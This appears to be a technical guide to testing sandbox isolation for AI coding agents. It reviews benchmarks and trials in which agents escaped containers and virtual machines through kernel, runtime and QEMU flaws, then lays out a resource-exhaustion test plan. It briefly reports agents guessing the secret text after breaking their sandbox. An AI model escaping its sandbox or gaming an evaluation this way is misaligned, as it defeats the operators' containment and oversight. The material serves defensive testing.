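Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 less than five months before it announced Mythos Preview. The comparison favors Mythos Preview because Opus 4.5 had a much smaller budget. The paper plots success against tokens used, which allows a fairer comparison at equal budgets.

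Mythos Preview did much better on level 5 tasks than on level 4 tasks, so the experts' difficulty ratings predicted its performance poorly. Half of its 14 failed attempts were on the two level 4 tasks, both of which involve Kubernetes. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 failed attempts.

### When agents crashed their sandboxes

The researchers searched the failed attempts in the update for signs that the sandbox had broken. They looked for attempts that ended in an unbroken series of failed commands, then matched the error output against known symptoms, such as a dead virtual machine or a broken container runtime.

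The sandbox had stopped responding in 68 of the four models' 107 failures (64%). This includes all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5. The models made about 360 attempts, so roughly one in five ended with a broken sandbox. The agents broke the sandboxes themselves while trying to exploit a weakness.

Marchand and colleagues distinguish outer crashes, in which the virtual machine stops responding, from inner crashes, in which the virtual machine keeps running but the container, its runtime or part of Kubernetes fails. Outer crashes typically followed attacks on the kernel, and inner crashes followed attacks on the runtime. Their breakdown covers 75 attempts rather than 68, perhaps because it includes the fifth model.

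| What failed | Attempts | Likely reach on a host shared by several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 18 | Every container on it |
| Kubernetes pod | 15 | Mainly the agent's own pod |
| Agent's shell | 13 | The agent's own session |
| Container runtime | 9 | Possibly the operator's ability to manage other containers |
| Kubernetes control interface | 6 | Management of the cluster |
| Smaller categories | 14 | Varies |

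The last column is an inference, because the benchmark ran each container in its own virtual machine, so there were no neighbouring containers to observe. The nested sandbox kept these crashes from affecting the computer running the harness, which is a good reason to use one for resilience tests too.

The median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript, which the paper describes as early. It may not have been early in absolute terms, because the harness kept asking the agent to continue after the crash, which made the transcript longer. If the sandbox broke at turn 50 and the agent then tried commands that couldn't work for another 400 turns, the crash would also appear at 11%. The median ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 39% for Opus 4.6, and some of that difference may come from how long each model continued after the crash.

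This would also fit the researchers' explanation for seeing no such crashes in the first round. They think each step carries a small risk of a crash that becomes noticeable only in very long attempts. They also think weaker models rarely got far enough to try the complicated attacks on the kernel and runtime. Even in the first round, though, a model reviewing the transcripts found cases where an agent had made its own task impossible, for example by deleting an essential file.

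The crashes also affected the results. On easy tasks, success kept rising with the token budget until it reached 100%, but on harder tasks it levelled off. The researchers consider this plateau inconclusive as evidence that extra tokens had stopped helping, because once a sandbox is broken, the agent cannot escape it however many more tokens it uses. An agent whose harness automatically replaced a broken sandbox might have continued to improve.

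After the sandbox broke, some agents began guessing the secret text, while others tried to tell the evaluators what had happened. A harness that detects a broken sandbox could end the run then and save most of the budget.

The benchmark counts a crash as an ordinary failure to escape, but a resilience test has to score it differently. The search for crashes covered only failed attempts that ended with an unresponsive sandbox, so it would have missed a host that froze for a minute and recovered, or damage during a successful escape. Since every agent was trying to break out through a planted weakness, the crash figures don't measure how often an agent crashes its sandbox during ordinary programming.

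### Gaps in the benchmark's own configuration

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended routes to the secret text. Two went through the virtual machine's login service, which the container could reach over the network and which still accepted the default credentials of the software used to create the machine. The researchers turned off password logins and replaced the default key. A defender can check from inside a container that the host's login service is unreachable, or at least that it rejects default credentials.

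The other two routes used a different kernel bug from the one the task was meant to test. The researchers had to install an old kernel to plant an old weakness, and that kernel contained other weaknesses from the same period. They removed an unnecessary kernel feature in one case and a capability in the other.

All four routes ended inside the virtual machine, so the outer sandbox still contained the agents. The researchers found the routes by reading the transcripts of successful escapes. If they had looked only at the scores, they would have credited the agents with exploiting weaknesses they hadn't used. A tester who builds a nested sandbox should expect similar gaps and check how an agent succeeded, especially when a task expected to be hard turns out to be easy.

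### From planted weaknesses to a real sandbox

The researchers planted the weaknesses, so the benchmark measures what an agent can do with a weakness, not whether a given deployment has one. Mythos Preview's 84% success rate is therefore not its chance of escaping from a particular company's containers. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended production system.

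The paper advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. The experiment alone doesn't establish this, since every task used a container that was outdated or had a planted weakness. The advice also rests on how often misconfigurations occur in practice, and on the National Cyber Security Centre's view that a shared kernel is generally not a strong enough boundary by itself.

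Edera, which sells an alternative to standard containers, quotes an earlier version of the paper's conclusion in its *Container Escape Benchmark*. In that version, correctly configured and updated container runtimes were still suitable for current models. The updated conclusion gives the stricter advice, which is the better default for an operator who hasn't tested a sandbox, because a container that was safe last month may have a known kernel flaw today.

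*SandboxBench*, part of the Inspect Evals collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect framework, comes closer to testing a given deployment. Eight of its 15 challenges involve escaping from a container, three involve sending data past network restrictions, and four involve finding planted passwords or keys. One of the escape challenges uses a default container with no planted weakness. Defenders can also replace the supplied container with their own configuration.

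To pass an escape challenge in SandboxBench, the agent must write a particular text to a file on the host, whereas SandboxEscapeBench only requires it to read one. An agent that could read every file on the host but change none would therefore count as contained in SandboxBench. A defender who cares about secrecy would also need to test whether the agent can read host files.

Given hints about which techniques to use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges, including five of the eight escapes. It didn't escape the default container. At least two of its failures came more from the set-up than from the sandbox's defences. One challenge lacked the service the agent was supposed to find, and another lacked files the agent needed to build a kernel module. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini passed the same five escape challenges, so with hints these challenges do little to distinguish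 strong agents from weak ones. Inspect Evals had not yet published results without hints.

SandboxBench reports a sandbox as "contained" when an agent fails to escape, but according to its documentation, the agent may also have carried out the attack incorrectly. If an agent fails to escape a defender's own container, the defender should therefore also test it on a copy with a planted weakness. If the agent can't escape the copy either, its failure against the real container is little evidence that the container is secure.

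SandboxBench's documentation includes two sample configurations for defenders to adapt. Neither limits memory or caps the number of processes to contain a fork bomb. The one labelled hardened also turns off Docker's system-call filter, though a comment suggests using a custom filter instead.

### Tests of virtual machines

One way to guard against agents escaping from containers with known weaknesses is to give each agent a separate kernel. Edera tested its own product, Edera Zones, which runs each workload in a small virtual machine. Edera reported that the product blocked 16 of the 18 scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench, reduced the effect of one kernel attack and failed to stop the attack through a writable host folder. It ran 14 of the scenarios on a live cluster and judged the other four from the product's design.

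Edera was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. It appears to have tried each known technique itself, without repeating the original benchmark's five agent attempts per task, so its claim that the escape rate fell from about 50% to zero compares two different measurements. The nine models in the first round together solved only ten of the benchmark's 18 scenarios, although Edera's headline says that language models escaped Docker 18 times.

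Edera also argues that the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, is the root cause of all 18 escapes. Its own result for the host folder contradicts this, because the agent had a separate kernel and could still read and change files on the host.

In a separate trial, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access inside an Edera virtual machine, the product's documentation, and answers to its questions. The agent worked for days without escaping. This test is more demanding than replaying known attacks, but it was a single trial of one model, run by the vendor.

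An independent test of a more common product, QEMU/KVM, had a different outcome. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a trial at the security company Trail of Bits with a preview of GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong security skills. Dinaburg told the agent to break out of a virtual machine on his Linux computer and read a file on the host. After each success, he updated the software and let it try again.

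| Software on the host | What the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 with a vulnerable kernel | A recently disclosed flaw in the host kernel | The host froze |
| Debian 12 with its latest kernel | A known flaw in QEMU's networking library, combined with a bug that had no CVE | Escape |
| The latest QEMU and networking library, built with few features | Three previously unknown flaws and a kernel bug that Debian hadn't fixed | Escape |

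Dinaburg counts three escapes, including the first, which he is confident the agent would have completed with more work. In that test, the agent's attack froze the host after about an hour, before the agent could read the file, and he had to restart the computer by hand. The freeze was interference rather than escape, but it would have been just as disruptive for any other agent on the machine.

A defender can partly guard against the weaknesses in the first two rows by checking the host's kernel and every library the virtual machine depends on. But installing all of Debian 12's updates wouldn't have fixed the networking library, because they didn't include the patch. No version check would have revealed the unknown flaws in the third row.

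The test involved one computer, one model and an older Linux distribution. Dinaburg had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, though the agent found attacks on those flaws too unreliable to use. The agent started on the host and connected to the virtual machine, which might have allowed it to cheat. Dinaburg accepted that risk because he could inspect the attack afterwards. The test shows that a capable agent can escape a fairly ordinary virtual machine within hours, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents would escape on other hosts.

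Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain such an agent, and that even a display adds exploitable code. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, which has far fewer features than QEMU, provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities. Dinaburg's agent could do anything inside the virtual machine. It was not also confined to a container there, as the National Cyber Security Centre recommends, and a container might have kept some of the vulnerable features out of its reach.

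SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that in 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac and gained access to the host's files. They used CVE-2026-46331, a Linux flaw that lets a process gain extra privileges.

Such a flaw would normally give an agent control of the virtual machine but not of the Mac running it. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict folder access suggests that the agent reached the Mac through shared folders. If so, the hypervisor may have worked correctly. The report is a short second-hand summary and doesn't show how much of the attack the agent worked out for itself. Linux developers fixed the flaw in mid-June. Anthropic now reportedly runs Cowork in its cloud by default, but people who run it locally still need the update.

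### Effects on neighbours

None of these tests measured what happened to another agent on the same host. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It is a set of 51 short programs designed for systems that run code written by language models, and each program attempts something a sandbox might need to prevent. Most try to read system information, change files or contact outside services, but seven attempt what the researchers call dangerous operations, which include using up the processor, flooding the network, filling the disk and shutting down the system.

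The researchers wrote the programs by hand, so the results don't depend on an agent's skill or willingness. They ran the suite on one installation of Dyff, a framework for evaluating AI systems. Its configuration prevented most of the serious risks, but the tests found environment variables that needed further review, since such variables can contain passwords.

The description of the processor test mentions preventing access by others, but the programs run inside the sandbox. They can detect whether they filled the disk or kept the processor busy, but not whether a neighbour slowed down or the management service stopped responding. Someone has to measure those effects from outside the sandbox while the programs run.

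*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers into 17 categories, none of which covers interference between agents under resource exhaustion. Two of the papers deal with undoing an agent's actions or returning its sandbox to an earlier state, which helps the agent that failed but not necessarily other agents on the same host. Rashidi searched for terms such as "sandbox" and "access control", so the survey may have missed relevant work on cloud computing. Rashidi also finds that researchers almost never compare kinds of isolation on the same benchmark.

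The earlier measurements of neighbours used purpose-built programs and replayed recordings, which are enough to test whether a limit holds. They can't show how often agents cause trouble for their neighbours in ordinary work, or whether a capable agent would find a way the tester hadn't thought of to exhaust the host.

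## How is a resilience test designed and run?

The basic method is to run several sandboxes on one machine, make one crash or exhaust its resources, and measure the effect on the others. *Quantifying the Performance Isolation Properties of Virtualization Systems* (Matthews, Hu and colleagues, 2007) used this method to compare virtualisation systems, and it suits tests of AI agents just as well.

### Two earlier benchmarks

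Matthews and colleagues ran four web servers on a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory, each in its own sandbox. Separate machines sent them requests, and under this normal load every response arrived within an acceptable time. The researchers then added one of six loads to one sandbox. The table shows the average share of acceptable responses that the other three servers lost.

| Load in one sandbox | VMware Workstation | Xen | OpenVZ | Solaris, no limits | Solaris, with limits |
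|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0% | 0.03% | 0% | No result | 0.06% |
| Fork bomb | 0% | 0.04% | 0.01% | No result | 0.04% |
| Processor | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| Disk | 0% | 1.67% | 2.52% | 1.48% | 1.59% |
| Sending network data | 0% | 0% | 21.3% | 4.20% | 1.00% |
| Receiving network data | 0% | 0.04% | No result | 1.24% | 92.73% |

"No result" means the servers became too unresponsive to measure. VMware Workstation and Xen run virtual machines, while OpenVZ and Solaris containers share one kernel, as Docker containers do.

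Running only the processor load would have made all five set-ups look about equal. On Solaris without limits, the memory load and the fork bomb each took down all four servers, while with limits the neighbours were barely affected. The limits may not have caused the 92.73% loss, because the set-up with limits also used a newer version of Solaris. Engineers at Sun, the maker of Solaris, couldn't explain the loss. A fair comparison would have changed only the limits.

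The benchmark was also insensitive to mild interference. The servers were lightly loaded, and any response that arrived in time counted as acceptable, so a neighbour could slow down noticeably without lowering its score. Recording the response times themselves is better.

*Containers and Virtual Machines at Scale* (Sharma, Chaufournier and colleagues, 2016) compared Linux containers with virtual machines on a server with four cores and 16 GB of memory. Each sandbox had two cores and 4 GB. When a fork bomb ran in a neighboring sandbox, a program compiling the Linux kernel never finished in a container, even when the two containers had separate cores. In a virtual machine, it finished with about 30% lower performance. The server ran Linux 3.19, and cgroups had no process limit until Linux 4.3, so the result shows what a fork bomb does without a process limit, which is still a common configuration.

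A program that kept allocating memory reduced throughput by 32% in a neighbouring container and by 11% in a neighbouring virtual machine, despite the 4 GB limits. When a neighbour used the disk heavily, the time per disk operation rose eightfold in containers and twofold in virtual machines. The virtual machines' disk performance was already 80% worse before this load, so their smaller ratio partly reflects a slower baseline. A tester should report absolute times as well as ratios.

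Sharma and colleagues also tried ordinary neighbours, some competing for the same resource and some using a different one. When containers shared all the cores instead of having their own, these neighbours caused up to 60% interference compared with running alone. A test suite that contains only fork bombs and the like would miss this interference.

### The procedure

1. Write down the boundary and the limits.
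2. Build a disposable copy of the production host inside a virtual machine with no route to real systems.
3. Place one aggressor (the sandbox that will misbehave), at least two neighbours under steady load, and a probe on the host.
4. Record a baseline.
5. Apply one load at a time, then several together.
6. Stop the aggressor from outside its sandbox.
7. Check recovery and look for leftovers.
8. Restore the copy and repeat.

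The written boundary should list what an agent may use and reach, such as 4 GiB of memory, 1,000 processes and one project folder. Without this list, nobody can tell whether an effect was interference or something the operator had allowed. The tester should read the limits from running sandboxes and add them up for the whole host.

The copy needs the same kernel, container daemon, runtime, images and harness as production, but none of production's credentials. Its virtual disk should have a fixed size, with all the space reserved on the physical machine in advance, because a disk that grows on demand could fill the physical machine during a disk test. The copy may behave differently from production where hardware matters, especially in disk speed, so the disk loads are worth repeating on a spare physical server if one is available.

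Using two neighbours instead of one helps identify the cause of a slowdown if one uses the same container image as the aggressor and the other uses a different image. A slowdown only in the neighbour with the same image suggests competition over shared files, while a slowdown in both suggests a shortage across the host.

Each type of sandbox needs its own baseline. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found that ordinary containers ran almost as fast as the bare machine. Secure containers, which put an extra layer between the container and the host's kernel, performed worst of the platforms tested, especially at reading and writing data. Disk performance that would indicate a problem in a Docker container may therefore be normal in a secure container. The aggressor's sandbox should be running but idle during the baseline, so that the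 load is the only thing that changes later.

The order in which programs start can change the outcome. In the Solaris test with limits, when the memory load started before the web server in the same container, the server couldn't get the memory it needed. When the server started first, it ran almost normally and the memory load got the errors. A tester should therefore control the start order and test both orders if both could occur in production.

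The tester should first try to stop the aggressor with the operator's normal method, such as a stop request to the container daemon. If that hasn't worked after a set time, say 30 seconds, a program on the host kills the whole cgroup. That program must already be running, because the host may be unable to start new ones. Resetting the virtual machine is the last resort. The tester should record which method worked and how long it took.

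Sometimes it helps to freeze the aggressor before killing it, so that the tester can examine its processes without the load getting worse. According to the Linux kernel documentation, freezing a cgroup stops all its processes, and a fatal signal can still kill them. The processes keep their memory while frozen.

Recovery requires the aggressor to be gone, the neighbours to be back at their baseline speed, the management service to be able to start a new sandbox, and the host to have no leftover mounts, network interfaces or shared files. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* page warns that a deleted cgroup still present in the kernel can use resources up to the limits it had when it was deleted, so a tester who deletes a 4 GiB sandbox and immediately starts another may briefly have both using memory on the host.

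Restoring a saved copy of the virtual machine between runs keeps the effects of one load from changing the next run's results. The restored machine may have little in its file cache, so it needs a few minutes of normal work before the next baseline is measured.

### The loads

Each load should reach a different limit or a different kind of shared work.

| Load | What it tests | Where harm would appear |
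|---|---|---|
| Starting processes without end | Process limits of the sandbox and the host | Neighbours, logins and the stop command |
| Allocating memory | Memory and swap limits | OOM kills outside the sandbox; slow disk |
| Reading more files than fit in memory | File cache | Neighbours reading the same files again from disk |
| Filling the disk with data or tiny files | Quotas for space and inodes | Failed writes in neighbours and in the host's logs |
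| Opening many files | Limits per process and for the host | Programs anywhere on the host failing to open files |
| Printing oversized tool output | Output caps in the harness and management service | Memory use of both |
| Crashing repeatedly | Crash handling and restart delays | Host processor time and daemon response times |
| Killing the sandbox in mid-write | Shared files and locks | Damaged or locked files that neighbours need |
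| Several agents at their limits at once | The sum of the limits | The whole host |

If agents have network access, the test should also include processor and network loads, because the largest surprises in the 2007 results came from network traffic.

Each load should be run at several strengths, because an agent that holds its memory just below the limit for ten minutes may cause a lot of disk reading without triggering any OOM kills. How fast the load rises also matters. Zheng and colleagues saw an agent's memory use change by as much as 2.9 GB within one second. At that rate, an empty 4 GiB sandbox would fill in about a second and a half, so a test that raises memory slowly may give a monitoring program more time to react than it would have in practice.

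A test that kills a sandbox mid-write needs to be repeated many times, because the damage depends on the exact moment of the kill. If one kill in twenty leaves a broken file, ten kills have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and fifty have a 92% chance.

Standard tools cover much of this list. On Linux, stress-ng can separately load processes, memory, files, disks and many parts of the kernel, and it can stop after a set time. By default, it restarts a memory load that the OOM killer has ended, so it behaves like an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. The Linux Test Project has tests for the kernel, including its cgroup limits. The Kubernetes node tests include checks that the kubelet evicts the right pods when a machine runs short of memory, disk space or process IDs.

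A good result from the last two shows that the kernel and Kubernetes enforce limits properly, but not that an operator has set any. General tools aren't built for a particular harness, so the tester usually has to write the loads for tool output and mid-write kills.

The load should start inside the sandbox, whichever tool generates it. The kernel charges memory to the cgroup where a process first used it and doesn't transfer the charge when the process moves. If a tester starts a memory load on the host and then moves it into the sandbox's cgroup, the memory already in use doesn't count toward the sandbox's limit.

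### What to record

| Reading | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Limits reached | `pids.events`, `pids.peak`, `memory.events` and `memory.peak` | Whether the load did what the tester intended |
| Time lost waiting | Pressure files of the host and each neighbour | Shortages of processor time, memory or disk access |
| Latency and errors | Probes in the neighbours | Harm that another agent would notice |
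| Kernel log | A copy on another machine | OOM kills, stuck processes and kernel errors |
| Daemon health | Response time, start time and memory use | Stalls, restarts and growing memory |
| Time to stop the aggressor | A clock outside the virtual machine | Whether the operator keeps control |

Testers check the aggressor's own counters first, because a load that never reached its limit hasn't tested it. The kernel's event files count events in a cgroup and everything below it, while the `.local` versions cover that cgroup alone. Comparing the two shows whether a sandbox reached its own limit or the agents together reached the limit of their parent cgroup.

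Weiner (2018) explains in *PSI* that the "some" line of a pressure file shows the share of time in which at least one task was waiting for a resource, and the "full" line shows the share in which every task with work to do was waiting. For processor time, "full" has no meaning for the whole host, and the kernel always sets it to zero.

Each line contains averages over 10, 60 and 300 seconds and a running total in microseconds. The averages hide short stalls. If a neighbour waits for 150 milliseconds, the five-minute average rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but the total rises by 150,000. A tester should read the total before and after each stage and calculate the difference. A program can also register for a kernel alert when waiting exceeds a threshold, such as 150 milliseconds within one second, which is useful for stopping a test that has gone too far.

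The neighbours' probes can be simple programs that repeatedly do something an agent needs, such as starting a process, opening a file or writing a small amount of data to disk, and they should do it on a fixed schedule. Suppose a probe is scheduled to make ten requests a second for three minutes, and the host freezes for 30 seconds. If the probe waits for each response before sending the next request, it records one slow request in about 1,500, and its 99th-percentile latency looks normal. If it instead times each request from when it was scheduled, it records 300 slow requests in 1,800 and a 99th-percentile latency of about 28 seconds.

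Simple probes may not reflect what an agent would experience, though. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called tool-call fidelity. The tester runs the same tool call once with guaranteed resources and once on a shared host, then compares the results and the times. Because times vary even without competition for resources, they compare whole distributions of times. In one experiment, they repeated each of ten tool calls ten times under three allocations of processors and memory, and smaller allocations made the calls slower and more variable.

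This measure can detect harm that produces no errors. In AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs faster, the agent times its own candidates and keeps the quickest correct one. Interference during timing can lead it to keep the wrong program. Li and colleagues found that sharing resources raised agents' final scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. A tester should therefore treat any change from a neighbour's baseline as possible interference, even an apparent improvement.

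Automatic retries can hide failures too. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running more agents than a host's memory would normally allow, retries a task up to five times in its experiments if the task runs out of memory or times out. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of failing, 99.9% of tasks would still finish within six attempts. *TenonAgent* reports out-of-memory kills and timeouts separately from completion times, and a resilience test should do the same for the tested agent's neighbours.

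The probe that monitors the test host has to keep working when the host fails. It should start before the load, with its files already open, and send each reading to another machine immediately. That machine should also detect when the test host stops sending a regular signal.

### Confirming that the probes detect harm

If the neighbours show no change, either the limits worked or the probes missed the damage. To find out which, the tester runs a positive control by removing one limit in the disposable copy, running the same load again and checking whether the probes now detect harm. The two Solaris set-ups in the 2007 benchmark were close to such a control, but they also differed in version.

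Removing one limit isn't always enough, because another may still contain the load. If the tester removes only the process limits, a 4 GiB memory limit can still keep the fork bomb to about 4,000 copies, as in the earlier example. On a host with 32,768 process IDs, the neighbours may be barely affected, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the probes don't work. Removing the memory limit as well helps, as does lowering the host's total number of process IDs so that the load can exhaust them.

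Some loads have no limit to remove. For a process killed while writing a file, the tester can put an incomplete file in the shared folder and confirm that the check finds it. For crashes, the tester can turn on a crash reporter that handles every crash on the host.

These controls mostly cause severe harm, and a probe that detects a frozen host may still miss a 10% slowdown. A milder control cuts one neighbour's processor allowance by a tenth, so a calculation that normally uses the whole allowance should take about 11% longer. If the probe can't distinguish this slowdown from the usual variation in its measurements, the test can only support claims about larger effects.

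The opposite error also needs a check. Several runs with an idle aggressor show how often the probes report harm when nothing has happened.

### Scripts and live agents

Scripts can apply the same load in every run, so a difference between two runs probably comes from the host or its settings. Scripts are therefore the right choice for comparing configurations and checking a fix.

Agents behave much less consistently from run to run. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same programming task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced a different solution each time. If the neighbours are affected in only one of three such runs, the cause might be the host, the agent's approach or chance.

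Agents can find ways to cause disturbances that the tester didn't think of, so some runs are driven by agents. In ordinary runs, agents do typical work while the probes take measurements, which gives some idea of how often trouble arises by accident. In adversarial runs, an agent inside the disposable copy is told to disturb its neighbours but not how. The harness should timestamp and save every tool call so that the tester can match a disturbance to the command that preceded it.

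When an agent finds a new route, the tester should script it, confirm that the script reproduces the harm, fix the weakness and add the script to the regular loads.

Adversarial runs need stronger precautions than scripted ones. The harness usually has to reach the model's provider over the internet, so it should run on a separate machine from the copy and exchange only tool calls and their output with it. Agents have broken out of ordinary virtual machines, as in Dinaburg's trial, so the physical machine hosting the copy should hold nothing of value and run nothing else.

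### Adding the escape checks

The same copy can be used to check for escapes, in three ways.

A configuration audit compares each running sandbox with the written boundary. It covers privileges, mounts, network access, user IDs and the versions of the kernel and runtime.

Denial tests attempt harmless versions of operations that the sandbox should refuse, such as writing a kernel setting's current value back to it. Each test also needs a control, because an operation may fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox's restrictions, such as the container lacking the necessary program. The tester should confirm that the same operation succeeds where it is allowed, for example by removing only that restriction from a second container in the copy and repeating the operation there.

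Marker files outside the sandbox work like the secret text file in SandboxEscapeBench. A thorough test places one on the host, one in each neighbour and one among the management service's files, each containing a different random text. If one of these texts appears in the agent's output, it shows which boundary failed. Checksums show whether the files have changed. The texts should be new for every run so that an agent can't repeat one from an earlier transcript.

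It makes sense to run the denial tests before, during and after a load, because a sandbox that passes every check on a quiet host could fail one during a resource shortage. A security monitor on the host might stop when memory runs out, and some programs allow a request when they can't reach the service that should approve it.

### When the sandbox is a virtual machine or userspace kernel

The procedure is the same when the agent runs in a virtual machine, but some readings mean something different. The host's process list shows the hypervisor's process and its threads instead of the agent's processes. A fork bomb inside the virtual machine therefore hardly changes the host's process count, and the host's process limit doesn't stop it. The tester has to read the process and memory counters inside the virtual machine, as well as the hypervisor's use of memory and processor time on the host.

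Memory limits need care because the hypervisor uses some memory beyond what it gives the sandbox. If a sandbox has 4 GiB and the host limits the hypervisor's cgroup to exactly 4 GiB, an agent that uses all its memory can get the whole virtual machine killed. When the agent's programs free memory, the hypervisor may not return it to the host, so host memory use can stay high after the load ends.

Stopping a sandbox may also depend on a program inside it. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) describes how Kata Containers, which runs containers in small virtual machines, uses a runtime on the host to send commands to an agent program (not an AI agent) inside each virtual machine. A fork bomb could leave this program without enough resources to respond. The test should therefore time both the normal stop request and the direct termination of the hypervisor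 process.

gVisor has two main parts, the Sentry, which handles system calls, and the Gofer, which provides access to files. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) notes that the host's kernel still handles some of the calls. Both parts run on the host, so the tester should confirm that they belong to the sandbox's cgroup and include them in its totals. Loads that involve files and network connections deserve the most attention, since those were the two that got past gVisor in the study of shared kernel objects.

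For either type, the tester should add a crash of the sandbox's own kernel to the loads. The tester should also add another level of marker files, so that one is inside the virtual machine but outside any container there, and one is on the host.

### A complete test plan

In this example, a host runs six coding agents in standard containers. Its disposable copy is a virtual machine with 16 processor cores, 32 GiB of memory and a fixed 200 GiB disk.

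| Resource | Each sandbox | Six sandboxes | Whole host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 GiB, no swap | 24 GiB | 26 GiB for all agents, 6 GiB for the host |
| Processes and threads | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 for all agents, out of 32,768 |
| Processor time | 2 cores | 12 cores | 4 cores left over |
| Disk | 20 GiB and 1 million inodes | 120 GiB | 200 GiB |
| Open files | 1,024 per process | No fixed total | Read from `file-max` |
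| Tool output | 1 MiB kept by the harness | 6 MiB | Not applicable |

The memory limit is just above 4,060 MB, the highest peak that Zheng and colleagues measured, so ordinary work should rarely reach it. One sandbox is the aggressor, and two neighbours, one of which uses the same image as the aggressor, run probes that make ten requests a second. The other three sandboxes replay recorded tool calls from ordinary coding tasks, including test suites that use between 500 MB and 2 GB. A copy of the harness runs in the same virtual machine, with scripts supplying the tool calls.

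Each run takes 20 minutes: five to restore the copy and warm it up, five for the baseline, three under load, and seven to stop the aggressor, watch the recovery and look for leftovers. At ten requests a second, each probe makes 3,000 requests during the baseline and 1,800 under load, so the 99th percentile under load depends on the 18 slowest requests.

| Load | Size | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
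| Processes | Start processes until the kernel refuses, then keep trying | Remove the process limits and lower the host's total to 3,000 |
| Memory | Pass 4 GiB, at full speed in three runs and at 50 MiB a second in two | Remove the memory limits of the sandbox and of all agents |
| File cache | Read 12 GiB of files repeatedly | Make the kernel reclaim a neighbour's file cache |
| Disk space | Fill the 20 GiB volume | Use a volume shared with the neighbours, with 10 GiB free |
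| Inodes | Create a million empty files | Use a shared volume with few free inodes |
| Open files | 900 processes with about 1,000 files each | Lower the host's maximum to 50,000 |
| Tool output | Print 10 GiB of text | Turn off the harness's cap |
| Crashes | Ten a second | Turn on a crash reporter without a cap |
| Kill in mid-write | 50 kills at random moments | Plant an incomplete file |
| Combined | Processes, memory and disk writes together | Remove all three limits |
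| Four agents at once | Four sandboxes at 4 GiB and 1,000 processes each | Raise each memory limit to 8 GiB and remove the limit for all agents |

In the last load, the three sandboxes that normally replay tool calls also become aggressors, so only the two sandboxes with probes remain as neighbours. The control for that load lets the four aggressors try to use the virtual machine's entire 32 GiB, so the tester should expect the machine to freeze.

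The tester runs each load five times and each control once, for a total of 66 runs, or 22 hours of unattended testing. Before these, the tester completes the configuration audit, five idle runs and the small control that cuts a neighbour's processor allowance from 2 cores to 1.8. Every run includes the denial tests and marker checks once during the baseline, once under load and once after recovery.

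The agent-driven part starts once running the scripts turns up no more problems that need fixing, because an agent would probably just rediscover the known ones. It consists of ten batches in which agents in all six sandboxes work on ordinary coding tasks, and ten one-hour adversarial runs, with the harness moved to its own machine.

An update to the kernel, the container daemon or the harness requires running every load once more, which takes 3 hours and 40 minutes. A change to the limits or the probes also requires new positive controls, which double that time.

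## What counts as a pass?

A full round of the example plan gives the tester readings from 66 scripted runs. The operator must use them to decide whether agents may work on that host. Two tempting shortcuts for making this decision give wrong answers.

Whether the agent survived is a poor criterion for a pass. If a sandbox has a 4 GiB memory limit and the OOM killer kills the agent at 4 GiB, the limit has worked. Several loads are expected to kill the agent, and the operator usually loses only that agent's unfinished work. Survival isn't a good sign either, since a fork bomb at its process limit keeps running until someone stops it.

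The other shortcut is to check only whether the host stayed up, which can miss failures. The kernel answers pings by itself, so a host can still respond to one when nobody can start a process on it. The operator of the notebook service complained about stalled containers and a stalled delete command, not a crashed machine.

### Five verdicts

A run gets five separate verdicts:

- **Containment:** every OOM kill and failed request for resources stayed in the aggressor's cgroup, and the host did little unaccounted work on its behalf.
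- **Neighbours:** their speed and error rates stayed within a stated margin of the baseline.
- **Control:** the operator could stop the aggressor by the normal method and start a new sandbox, both within a stated time.
- **Recovery:** the host got back all the memory, processes, disk space and mounts, and the logs survived.
- **Boundary:** no marker text came out, no marker file changed, and every denial test still ended in a refusal.

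The run passes only if all five verdicts are passes, because an average would let four good results hide an escape. If the load never reached its intended limit, or the positive control showed that the probes can't detect harm, the run gets no verdict and the tester repeats it.

A new sandbox counts toward the control verdict only if its resource limits are in place. AI Engineer's developer guide *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* explains that the Open Container Initiative's runtime rules forbid creating a container if its settings can't be applied. A host short of memory is a good place to check that the runtime follows this rule.

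The other verdicts depend on the logs. If the kernel log has a one-minute gap, nobody can rule out an OOM kill in a neighbour during that minute.

### Choosing the margins

Unless a standard or contract sets the numbers, the operator chooses them and should write them down before the test, because someone who picks a margin after seeing the results can make almost any host pass.

The idle runs set the smallest usable margin. If a neighbour's 99th-percentile latency varies by 10% when nothing is happening, a 5% margin would fail an idle host. The largest acceptable margin depends on the agents' work. An operator whose agents compare how fast programs run needs a much narrower margin than one whose agents edit documentation.

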